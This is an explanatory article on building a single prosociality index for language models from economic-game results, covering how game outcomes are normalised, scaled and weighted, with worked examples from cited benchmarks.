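# Combining results from many games into one score of how prosocial an AI model is

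## The games and what an index of them is meant to show

Prosociality means acting to benefit others or a group, often giving something up to do so. Psychologists and economists have long studied it in people with economic games, which are short, artificial situations with fixed rules where every choice earns money or points for the player and somebody else. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads the rules as text and answers with a choice, and the researcher calculates what everyone involved earns from it.

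A prosociality index would combine a model's results from several of these games into one number, so that anyone could rank models by it. The alternative is a profile, which lists the results game by game. Both are based on the model's behaviour. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines prosocial behaviour as voluntary action intended to benefit others or the collective, but a game cannot record intention. A model that gives away half its money would get the same result whether it did so out of something like concern for the other player or because its training text is full of people splitting things evenly.

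### Six games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each instead of 2. The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the fraction of decisions in which a player cooperates.

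Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is not a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A Pareto optimum can be unfair. The 3–0 outcome is one, because any change would leave the defector worse off. A game is a social dilemma when, as here, each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

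The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, three players each hold one point, which they can keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three players share it equally, including anyone who put nothing in. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does. A player who holds back while the other two contribute gets 2 points and leaves them with 1 each. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe the incentive as a ratio, the pool's multiplier divided by the number of players. Here it is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so a player gets back only half of each point they contribute. Selfish players contribute nothing whenever the ratio is below 1, although the group gains from every contribution as long as the multiplier is above 1. Researchers usually measure the share of the endowment that a player contributes.

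A common-pool resource game runs the other way, with players taking from a shared stock. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, who tested 41 models on six games, let each of ten players take between 0 and 10 units from a stock of 100. Whatever remains triples in value, and the players split it equally:

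payoff = own extraction + 3 × (100 − total extraction) / 10

Everyone ends with 30 units if nobody takes anything, and with 10 if everyone takes 10. If only one player takes 10, that player ends with 37 and the others with 27. Each unit taken gives the taker a net gain of 0.7 but lowers the group's total by 2, so selfish players are predicted to take the maximum. The measure is average extraction, and in this game a lower number is more prosocial.

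In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In the version in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model splits $100 and replies with a single whole number, the amount it gives away. The measure is the share given, which is zero for a selfish player. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, notes that researchers widely use the game to study prosocial behaviour and fairness, though it is somewhat artificial and has few real parallels.

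In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say $20 out of $100. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the other $80. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) point out in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* that people don't play this way. The main measures are the size of the offer and the lowest offer a responder will accept. Unlike a large gift in the dictator game, a high offer may reflect fear of rejection rather than generosity.

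In the trust game, a sender can give money to a second player, the rules multiply it, and the second player decides how much to return. In *Social Priors* (2026), the model starts with $10, the other player starts with nothing, and any amount the model sends is tripled. If the model sends all $10, the other player holds $30. Returning half leaves both with $15, and returning nothing leaves the sender with nothing. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing. Researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. In the human baselines in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), senders hand over about half their money and get back about 37 per cent of the tripled sum, so a typical sender of $5 comes out about 55 cents ahead.

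The prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the common-pool game are clearly social dilemmas. The dictator game isn't one, because the sum is fixed and selfishness changes only who gets it. The same is true of the ultimatum game as long as the responder accepts. Tewolde and colleagues count their trust game as a social dilemma, but the selfish reason not to send money is indirect, because a sender sure of a good return would gain by sending it. An index over all six games therefore mixes giving something up to make the total larger with giving something up to divide it differently.

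### Cooperation, fairness and welfare

Three measures run across the games. A cooperation measure is how often a player takes the cooperative action, a fairness measure is how evenly the payoffs are divided, and a welfare measure is how large the total payoff is. They are easy to confuse because full cooperation often scores well on all of them. The other outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma separate them:

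| Outcome | Payoffs | Cooperation rate | Fairness (lower payoff ÷ higher) | Welfare (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| One cooperates | 0 and 3 | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0% | 1 | 2 |

Two defectors are as fair to each other as two cooperators. A model that cooperates with a defector raises the total payoff but produces the most unequal result in the game.

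The trust game has the same problem, but more severely. A sender who gives away all $10 and gets nothing back creates the largest possible total, $30, but the least equal division of it. Players can also give away more than an even split. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90 to $99 out of $100 as proposer in the ultimatum game. Such offers score high for giving and low for even division, while total welfare is $100 whatever the offer, as long as the responder accepts.

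How closely cooperation tracks welfare depends on the game. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, at a fixed payoff setting, the cooperation rate fully determines the group's average earnings, so recording both adds no information. In their volunteer's dilemma, every player benefits if at least one volunteers, but each volunteer gives up some points, so extra volunteers only lower the group's total. For example, with three players, a benefit of 4 points each and a loss of 1 point per volunteer, the total falls from 11 points with one volunteer to 9 with three, even though the cooperation rate triples.

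Welfare can be defined in more than one way. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes stories built on two-player games, compares three definitions: the sum of the payoffs (utilitarian welfare), the lower of the two payoffs (Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls) and the product of the two players' gains over their worst possible payoffs (Nash welfare). All three pick the same best outcome in 90 per cent of the stories, so the choice of definition usually doesn't affect a benchmark that checks only whether players reached the best outcome. The choice can matter more when a benchmark gives partial credit, because the definitions can rank the other outcomes differently. In the table above, the sum ranks exploitation (3) above mutual defection (2), while the minimum and the product both rank mutual defection (1) above exploitation (0).

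All of these numbers also depend on who the other player is. A model plays copies of itself in self-play and other models in cross-play. A model that always cooperates earns 2 points a round against its copy but nothing against a constant defector, which earns 3. Cobben and colleagues report self-play in their main results because the scores then reflect a model's own choices. They found that cross-play scores were 6 points lower on average, and that most of the drop came from the most cooperative models. Liu and colleagues point out that self-play complicates comparisons, because changing the model also changes its partners and therefore the history it responds to.

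### Who wants a single number

A developer can use an index to check whether a newer version of a model is more or less prosocial than an older one. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for seven families of openly released models, before and after the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When they gave the models forty past rounds instead of two, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the raw models and by about 8 and 11 points at the two later training stages. The games and weights can be fairly arbitrary for such comparisons as long as they stay the same across versions, but a developer who sees a drop will then want the profile to find out where it came from.

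A buyer wants to know whether an agent will behave well in the job it is about to get. McCombs School of Business' *Audits Help Change a Chatbot's Bad Behavior* describes a behavioural audit that lets an organisation check whether an available model already suits its values and uses before deciding to retrain it. The result may no longer hold after an upgrade. Affonso gives the example of an organisation that moves from GPT-4o Mini, which had a cooperation rate of 50.3 per cent in his data, to GPT-5 Mini, which had a rate of 6.3 per cent. A single public index also can't serve all buyers equally well, because they want different things. A firm whose agents share a computing budget has reason to care about the common-pool game, whereas one that is hiring a negotiator may not want a generous agent at all.

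Regulators would need more than a ranking. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose estimating models' preferences from games with real incentives and using the estimates in disclosure, certification and insurance. Certification needs a pass mark, and a score that only ranks models can't provide one, because a model's rank can change when another model is released.

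### What exists now

As of 4 December 2026, there seems to be no established prosociality index for language models. Searches that day found profiles, averages by category and several overall scores, but no accepted score that combines cooperation, fairness and welfare across the standard games.

Many researchers report separate scores without combining them into one. Kumar and colleagues report an average for each of six games, and Affonso, with 25 models and 38 games, reports results by category. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also compares models game by game, but it measures how closely they resemble people. None of its twelve models cooperated at a rate between 0.20 and 0.50, the range reported for humans in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that always cooperates would also fall outside that range, so similarity to humans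 can't be used to measure prosociality.

Xie and colleagues came close to a single number by another route. They asked which weight *b* best explains a chatbot's choices if, in the simplest version of their formula, it is maximising

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

A value of 1 means pure selfishness and 0 means pure selflessness. Averaged over the games, the best-fitting value was 0.5 for each of the five leading chatbots of mid-2024 and 0.6 for humans. This value can't be used to rank the five models because it is the same for all of them.

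Researchers who average results across games tend to average one kind of measure. Liu and colleagues give equal weight to cooperation rates in six games with two choices. They keep a seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, separate because its result is the size of a claim rather than a rate. GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues, is probably the closest to an index. It scores fifteen models by how often they take the action that maximises the total payoff, then averages over six games, weighting each game by its number of stories. The prisoner's dilemma has about a third of the weight because it supplies 490 of the 1,535 stories. Scores ranged from 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.33 for Qwen3 30B.

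That average is a welfare score, though, and some of its games involve no sacrifice. In the coordination stories, the players only have to choose the same option, and in the "no conflict" stories, which serve as a sanity check, nearly every model scored 1.00. Models with the same average can also differ widely on individual games. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash tie at 0.63, but in the prisoner's dilemma GPT-5.2 scored 0.59 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18. In the stag hunt, where cooperation leads to the best outcome but is risky unless the other player also cooperates, GPT-5.2 scored 0.31 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.85.

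Overall scores for how well a model plays games measure something different. Tewolde and colleagues play every model against every other and report average payoffs, which were highest for the Gemini 3 models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* puts such results on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, the cooperative outcome. But payoff is what a player earns for itself, and in some pairings the quickest way to earn it is to exploit a cooperator.

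Several other scores have names or aims close to a prosociality index:

- Zhou and colleagues average each model's answers over six everyday situations such as donating and recycling, but the answers are stated intentions on a seven-point scale. They chose such situations partly because they consider economic games too narrow a view of prosociality.
- *SocialEval* (2025) has a "Prosocial" average that records how often a model achieves its goals in social scenarios.
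- Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a rough ordering of five models, with Claude Opus 4.8 first, by how considerately they treat other AI models.
- The ProSocial AI Index in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Your AI System Ethical?* is a review grid that organisations fill in about their own systems.
- The Alignment Index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page does give one grade per model, from four equally weighted dimensions, which draw on European law and the group's own evaluations.

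### Three invented models

There is no accepted index, so the easiest way to see what each step of building one does is with a made-up example. The table below gives scores for three imaginary models. Each score summarizes a model's results over several games and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most prosocial result possible on that measure.

| Model | Cooperation | Fairness | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
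| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each of these combinations could occur. A could be a model that cooperates with almost anyone, including defectors, and so often gets the smaller payoff. B splits payoffs evenly but often misses chances to increase the total. C seldom cooperates, but does so in the games where cooperation adds most to the total.

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. No model in the table dominates another. A beats B on cooperation and welfare but loses on fairness, and it beats C only on cooperation. B beats C on cooperation and fairness but has only half of C's welfare score. A model that dominated the other two would rank first on any index that rewards higher scores on all three measures. Here, the order depends on how much a point of fairness is worth in points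 of cooperation or welfare, which can't be determined from the table.

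## Turning each game's result into a comparable score

The scores in the three-model table all run from 0 to 1, and a higher score always means more prosocial. The raw results are in different units, such as tokens contributed in a public goods game, units taken in a common-pool game, and dollars offered in an ultimatum game. Averaging them requires three choices. The first is the direction, which is whether a higher raw result counts as more or less prosocial. The second is the reference points, which are the two results that will stand for 0 and 1. The third is the scale, which determines how much a given gap between two models counts. Putting results with different units or ranges on a common scale is called normalisation.

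### Direction

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMA-Bench, which scores models from 0 to 100 in eight games and averages the eight scores. Ten copies of the same model play together in each game. The thirteen models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is out of date. But the paper contains every formula and score, so readers can recalculate the results after changing which behaviour earns a higher score.

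In its public goods game, each player has 20 tokens a round, and the pot doubles before all ten players share it. A player gets back 0.2 tokens for each token contributed, while the group as a whole gets 2. The score is

score = 100 × (20 − average contribution) / 20

so a model that contributes nothing gets 100.

In the diner's dilemma, ten diners split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish (price 10, worth 15 to the eater) or a costly one (price 20, worth 20). Switching to the costly dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1 to that diner's share of the bill, so a selfish diner switches. If everybody does, everybody ends up with 20 − 20 = 0 instead of 15 − 10 = 5. The score is

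score = 100 × (1 − share of orders for the cheap dish)

so the top mark goes to a model that always orders the costly dish. Affonso lists the same game among his cooperation games, where the cheap dish is presumably the cooperative choice.

Huang and colleagues do this on purpose, because they want to know whether a model can find the strategy that earns it the most. The rescaling rules in their appendix fit that aim. The public goods formula even reverses direction when the multiplier exceeds the number of players, because contributing then leaves the contributor better off. A score based on the group's total would reverse at a multiplier of 1 instead, because below 1 every contribution shrinks the total. Huang and colleagues also tried multipliers of 0, where nobody gets anything back, and 0.5, where each token contributed leaves the contributor 0.95 tokens worse off and gives the other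 nine players only 0.45 between them.

A score that rises as the model cooperates less is easy to misread. In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, on GPT-4o. Its public goods score fell from 90.9 to 88.6 and its diner's dilemma score from 10.7 to 7.5. They write that GPT-4o contributed less and chose the more expensive dish, but by their formulas it contributed slightly more and chose that dish less often. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs, so the jailbreak probably had little effect.

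Reversing the two scores means subtracting each from 100. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the published leader, has eight scores that add up to 558.4, an average of 69.8. Its 100.0 in the public goods game becomes 0, its 35.9 in the diner's dilemma becomes 64.1, and the sum falls to 486.6, an average of 60.8. The same calculation for some of the other models gives:

| Model | Public goods score | Diner's dilemma score | Published average | Average with both reversed |
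|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 100.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 10.7 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 90.6 | 48.1 | 65.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.2 | 0.9 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 83.7 | 79.9 | 62.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 81.3 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 61.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 61.3 |

Although the models' behavior is unchanged, GPT-4o moves into first place, Gemini-1.5-Pro drops to fifth of the thirteen, and LLaMA-3.1-70B falls from third to ninth.

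The direction in which a game is scored can also decide whether a change to a model looks like an improvement. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its average rose from 45.9 to 57.9. Most of the gain came from the diner's dilemma, where its score rose from 4.0 to 82.5 because it started ordering the costly dish. If the scoring of both dilemmas is reversed, the same instruction lowers the average from 59.6 to 48.2.

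Even with two of its eight games fixed, GAMA-Bench isn't a prosociality index. Its auction gives more points to bidders who bid further below what the item is worth to them. Its pirate game, in which players vote on how to divide 100 coins, treats a proposal that keeps 96 for the proposer as the ideal opening. Even in the games that Huang and colleagues class as cooperative, scores don't track the group's payoff very well. In "divide the dollar", ten players claim shares of 100 coins and all get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. The score depends only on how far the sum is from 100, so total claims of 110 and 90 both score 90, although the group earns nothing in the first case and 90 coins in the second.

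An index made from just the two dilemmas would run into another problem, which is that they rank the thirteen models differently. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, rank the models in each game, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and add up the squares of the differences. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is

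correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squares add up to 436, so the correlation is 1 − 2,616/2,184, or about −0.20. Reversing both scores doesn't change it, because both rankings reverse together. With only thirteen models, a correlation would have to be beyond roughly ±0.56 to pass the usual 5 per cent test, so this one could easily be chance and isn't evidence that generosity in one game goes with selfishness in the other. It also doesn't support treating the two games as interchangeable.

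The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 contributed about 82 per cent of its tokens in the public goods game, the most of any model, but ordered the costly dish 67 per cent of the time. Qwen-2-72B contributed only about 19 per cent but always ordered the cheap dish. If both games are scored so that higher means more prosocial, GPT-3.5 averages 57.7 and Qwen-2-72B averages 59.4, so the two models score nearly the same despite behaving in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues suggest that a similar pattern in GPT-4 arises because the model avoids risk and spends little. A thrifty model would order the cheap dish and keep its tokens, so it would look considerate in the dining game and selfish in the public goods game.

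The wording of the rules could also explain some of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 scored 4.0, 3.5, 0.0, 57.0 and 18.5 on five phrasings of the diner's dilemma.

### Acts with no agreed direction

For contributions and cheap dishes, there is at least a clear prosocial direction once the payoffs are known. Some acts don't have one.

If the responder in an ultimatum game is offered $20 out of $100, a welfare measure favours accepting, because rejection leaves both players with nothing. A measure based on the gap between the two payoffs favours rejecting, because that reduces the gap from $60 to zero. The ratio of the lower payoff to the higher is undefined after a rejection, since both payoffs are zero. One can also see rejection as giving up $20 to enforce a norm of fair division, which might lead to better offers in future. But in a game played once with a stranger, the responder gets no benefit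 from enforcing the norm, and the proposer loses $80.

Models differ a lot in the lowest share they would accept. When Araujo and Uhlig asked six of them, the average was 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 47 per cent for Mistral 7B, which would rule out an offer of $45 out of $100. An index that counts acceptance as prosocial would rank GPT-5 mini highest. But GPT-5 mini was also the least generous proposer, offering 7.5 per cent on average. Its readiness to accept almost anything therefore looks more like payoff maximisation than forbearance, the same selfish reasoning that leads it to make low offers.

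Costly punishment has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues include a version of their common-pool game in which a player can pay 1 token to take 2 tokens from somebody in the same group. Suppose one player extracts 10 units and the other nine extract nothing, so that the taker ends with 37 and everyone else with 27. If a groupmate spends 5 tokens on sanctions, the taker drops to 27, the groupmate drops to 22, and the total falls from 280 to 265. If the sanction makes the taker extract nothing in the next round, everyone gets 30 and the total is 300, which is 20 more than without the sanction. So the punishment lowers welfare by 15 in the round where it happens, but makes up for it if it works for even one round.

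A raw count of sanctions can't distinguish this from spite. The same 5 tokens used against a player who had taken nothing would cut that player's payoff from 27 to 17, and the count would be the same. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of public goods games, treats enforcement as something cooperation may need, and tests whether models will give up some of their own payoff to enforce the norm as well as follow it themselves. Kumar and colleagues score only the average extraction, so a sanction affects the score only if it changes how much players take. This avoids judging whether punishment is good or bad, but it also ignores the tokens lost to punishment, so a group that restrains itself voluntarily gets the same score as one that needed a lot of punishment to reach the same average extraction.

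The conflict between equality and total payoff is clearest when the model has nothing at stake. For example, it might have to choose between giving two strangers $40 each and giving one $30 and the other $70. The equal split scores higher on a Rawlsian measure, which counts only the lower payoff ($40 against $30). The unequal split scores higher on total payoff ($100 against $80) and on Nash welfare, which is the product of the payoffs if the worst possible payoff is zero (2,100 against 1,600). Neither choice is selfish, and I don't think the meaning of "prosocial" is settled enough to say which is more prosocial.

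The practical solution is to measure fairness and welfare separately, as the three-model table does, so that a choice like this raises one score and lowers the other.

Even for ultimatum offers, more is better only up to a point. If larger offers always scored higher, Llama 3.2 3B would do best among Araujo and Uhlig's models, with an average offer of 67.9 per cent. If the aim is an even split, a natural score is 1 minus one-fiftieth of the offer's distance from 50 per cent, in percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B then gets 0.64, about the same as the 0.66 for a DeepSeek model that offers 33.1 per cent. In their explanations, models often described very generous offers as the safest way to avoid rejection.

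A measure that scores an even split highest also has to score each decision before averaging, because very high and very low offers can average out to nearly even. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44 per cent on average, but in $10 games against another AI, it gave away about 92 per cent when playing for itself and about 20 per cent when advising a human. A model that made those two offers equally often would average 56 per cent and score 0.88. Scoring each offer separately gives 0.16 and 0.40, an average of 0.28.

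### Reference points

Once the direction is settled, most normalisations have the same form:

score = (result − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

The low reference is the less prosocial result, even if it is the larger number. In the common-pool game, the low reference could be taking 10 units and the high reference taking none. A model that takes 4 units then scores (4 − 10)/(0 − 10) = 0.6.

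Those two references are the game's Nash equilibrium and its Pareto optimum. Kumar and colleagues use the same pair but reverse the scale, with 0 at the Pareto optimum and 1 at the Nash equilibrium. The advantage of this pair is that it comes from the rules of the game, so a model's score doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

Pareto optimality can't set the high reference in every game. In the dictator game, every division of the money is a Pareto optimum, including the one where the dictator keeps everything, because any change makes one of the players worse off. The high reference has to be chosen another way, and the score depends on that choice. A model that gives $40 out of $100 scores 0.8 if an even split counts as 1, and 0.4 if giving everything away counts as 1.

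Other games have too many equilibria. In Kumar and colleagues' weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. Whenever everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone. Everyone choosing 10 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is also the best result for the group. Using it as both the equilibrium reference and the best-result reference would mean dividing by zero, so the index builder has to pick a worse equilibrium, probably the one where nobody makes any effort.

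Scores can instead be measured from the human average, which readers may find easier to interpret. Affonso cites a human cooperation rate of about 37 per cent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. With that as 0 and full cooperation as 1, Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 71.5 per cent becomes (71.5 − 37)/(100 − 37) = 0.55, and GPT-5 Nano's 1.5 per cent becomes −0.56. A negative score means the model cooperates less than the human average. But most of Affonso's games last ten rounds, and players have reasons to cooperate in a repeated game that they don't have in a single round, so the human rate isn't directly comparable.

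Human averages also vary with the study and the version of the game. For public goods games, Affonso cites an average contribution of 37.7 per cent, while Kumar and colleagues give 40 to 60 per cent for early rounds, with a decline later. A model that contributes 39 per cent is therefore above Affonso's average but below Kumar and colleagues' early-round range. For the common-pool game, Kumar and colleagues report that people extract 40 to 60 per cent of the socially optimal level. This range can't serve as a reference in their own version of the game because the optimal level there is zero.

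Using humans as a reference point is different from scoring similarity to them. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) uses measures of similarity, including the Wasserstein-1 distance, and averages them over seven games with equal weights. The Wasserstein-1 distance is roughly how far one set of choices would have to shift to match another. In a game with two options, a model that cooperates 10 percentage points more often than people is the same distance from them as one that cooperates 10 percentage points less often.

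The remaining common choice is to use the tested models themselves as reference points, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, does this after changing the sign of every metric where lower is better. There may be little alternative for some results. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in games like theirs, where one player's gain needn't be another's loss, how well a model does on payoff can only be measured relative to the other agents it plays. A cooperation rate is easier to scale because it already runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

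A compromise is to choose two reference models and keep them fixed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a scale, where 0 is the score of a model whose performance the developers aim to match or beat and 1 is the score of a stronger model that serves as the target. Scores can go below 0 or above 1, so a later model can pass the target without requiring a new scale. Aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

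### Scale

Two formulas account for much of the normalisation in practice, and *Absolute Ranking* (2024) gives both. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest results among the models tested:

min-max score = (result − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A z-score counts how many standard deviations a result is above or below the average, where the standard deviation is a measure of how spread out the models are:

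z-score = (result − average) / standard deviation

*ScoringBench* (2026) compares models that make predictions from tables of data. It converts the models' scores on each dataset to z-scores, then averages each model's z-scores over the datasets. A prosociality index could do the same with games in place of datasets.

The choice matters even when every result already runs from 0 to 1. In the three-model table, min-max scaling turns the cooperation scores of A, B and C into 1, 0.5 and 0. Their fairness scores become 0, 1 and 0.6, and their welfare scores become 0.625, 0 and 1. The equal-weight averages are:

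| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.583 | 0.567 | 0.533 | A, B, C |
| Min-max | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.533 | A, C, B |
| z-scores | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.02 | A, C, B |
| Ranks (best 1, middle 0.5, worst 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | three-way tie |

B and C change places because the models are closer together on welfare than on the other measures. The welfare scores span 0.40 and the cooperation scores 0.60, so dividing by the span multiplies welfare differences by 2.5 and cooperation differences by 1.67. Before scaling, B leads C by 0.30 on cooperation and 0.20 on fairness and trails by 0.40 on welfare, so it is ahead by 0.10 in total. After min-max scaling, its leads are 0.5 and 0.4 and its deficit is 1.0, so it is behind by 0.10. The weights are nominally equal in both cases, but min-max scaling makes a point of welfare count 1.5 times as much as a point of cooperation.

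In real results, the ranges can differ much more. Affonso's 25 models had coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85, but cooperation rates between 0.015 and 0.715. Min-max scaling would stretch both to run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.23 in coordination would count for as much as a gap of 0.70 in cooperation. This makes sense if small differences in coordination matter as much as large ones in cooperation. But if the models have similar coordination rates because they behave in nearly the same way, the scaling mostly enlarges noise.

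Min-max scores also change when another model is added to the comparison. Suppose model D scores 0.50 for cooperation, 0.50 for fairness and 0.10 for welfare, which is worse than B on every measure. D lowers the bottom of the welfare scale from 0.40 to 0.10, so B's welfare score rises from 0 to 0.43 and A's from 0.625 to 0.79. The new averages are 0.643 for B, 0.595 for A, 0.533 for C and 0.311 for D, which moves B from last place to first. Adding D also moves B into first place with z-scores, but it doesn't change the other models' averages without rescaling.

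*Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which compares ways of ranking language systems, counts how often adding a system changes real benchmark rankings. An index builder can run a similar check by leaving out one model at a time.

It is also worth recalculating the ranking under several normalisations, as the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) did for its ranking of countries. Its alternatives included min-max scaling, z-scores, percentile ranks and fixed "goalposts" at the theoretical limits of each indicator. Fixed limits are probably the best default for an index that has to compare model versions over several years, because adding a new model leaves every existing score unchanged. But the index's designers have to justify the limits they choose. In the dictator game, for example, they have to say whether a model earns a perfect score by giving away half the money or all of it.

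## Choosing weights, and which rankings survive a change of weights

Once every measure runs from 0 to 1 in the same direction, the simplest index is a weighted average:

index = *c* × cooperation + *f* × fairness + *w* × welfare

The weights *c*, *f* and *w* are zero or more and add up to 1. The ratio of two weights determines how much a model must gain on one score to offset a loss on the other. If cooperation has a weight of 0.50 and fairness 0.25, a model that loses 0.10 on cooperation has to gain 0.20 on fairness to keep the same index.

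The three-model table has no natural winner, so the weights decide the order. Giving one measure 60 per cent and the other two 20 per cent each produces these scores:

| Measure with 60 per cent | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.44 | A, B, C |
| Fairness | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.52 | B, C, A |
| Welfare | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | C, A, B |

Each model comes first, second and last once. A developer who chose the weights after seeing the scores could rank any of the three first, which is a good reason to publish the weights before running the games.

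### Equal weights

Most composite indices use equal weights, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook also warns that equal weighting is still a choice of weights. An index builder has to decide what to weight equally, and the natural options can give very different results.

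Affonso's 38 games fall into eight categories. Anyone combining them into one score could give the same weight to every game or to every category:

| Category | Games | Equal weight per game | Equal weight per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 10 | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Coordination | 6 | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Strategic depth | 5 | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Competition | 4 | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Risk | 4 | 10.5% | 12.5% |
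| Fairness | 3 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Trust | 3 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Negotiation | 3 | 7.9% | 12.5% |

If every game has equal weight, cooperation counts 3.3 times as much as fairness because the battery has more cooperation games. Freshwater Health Index's *Weighting Indicators* (2019), a manual for scoring river basins, makes the same point about indicators in general, so it recommends a separate weighting exercise.

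Equal weight per category removes this imbalance but creates another between individual games. Each fairness game gets 4.2 per cent of the index and each cooperation game 1.25 per cent, so the dictator game counts as much as 3.3 prisoner's dilemmas. Half of the index goes to coordination, strategic depth, competition and risk, which mostly have little to do with prosociality. If the builder keeps only cooperation, fairness and trust, each gets a third. The weights also depend on where the category boundaries are. If the builder then merges fairness and trust into a single "sharing" category, cooperation rises to a half.

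Equal weights are easy to explain, and nobody has to defend a particular set of numbers. They also leave less room for tuning the index to favour a model. But they can hide the lack of any reason for the weights. For example, *Measuring Quality of Maternal and Newborn Care in Developing Countries* describes an index of skilled care at birth that was the percentage of 43 criteria met. Giving the mother an oxytocic drug, which makes the womb contract, counted as much as recording whether she had gone into labour.

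### Double counting

Four of Affonso's ten cooperation games are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. If every game has equal weight, these four make up 10.5 per cent of the index, more than the three fairness games combined. If they all measure the same thing, the index counts it four times. According to the OECD handbook, if two measures with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ capture the same dimension, that dimension has a weight of *w*₁ + *w*₂.

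Suppose one model scores 0.9 in all four variants of the prisoner's dilemma and 0.3 in the other six cooperation games, while another scores 0.5 in all ten. The first model ranks higher, with an average of 0.54 against 0.50. If the four variants count as one game, the first model's average falls to (0.9 + 6 × 0.3)/7 = 0.39, and it ranks below the second, whose average is still 0.50.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) addresses this problem in collections of AI benchmarks by comparing the benchmarks' descriptions and giving less weight to any benchmark that closely resembles many others. Lin and Lin also found that giving each benchmark one fixed weight can backfire when developers report different benchmarks for different models. For example, if each prisoner's dilemma variant has a quarter of a normal game's weight, a model with results for only two variants has a score in which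 the dilemma counts only half as much as a normal game. They therefore calculate the weights separately for each model, using the benchmarks it has results for.

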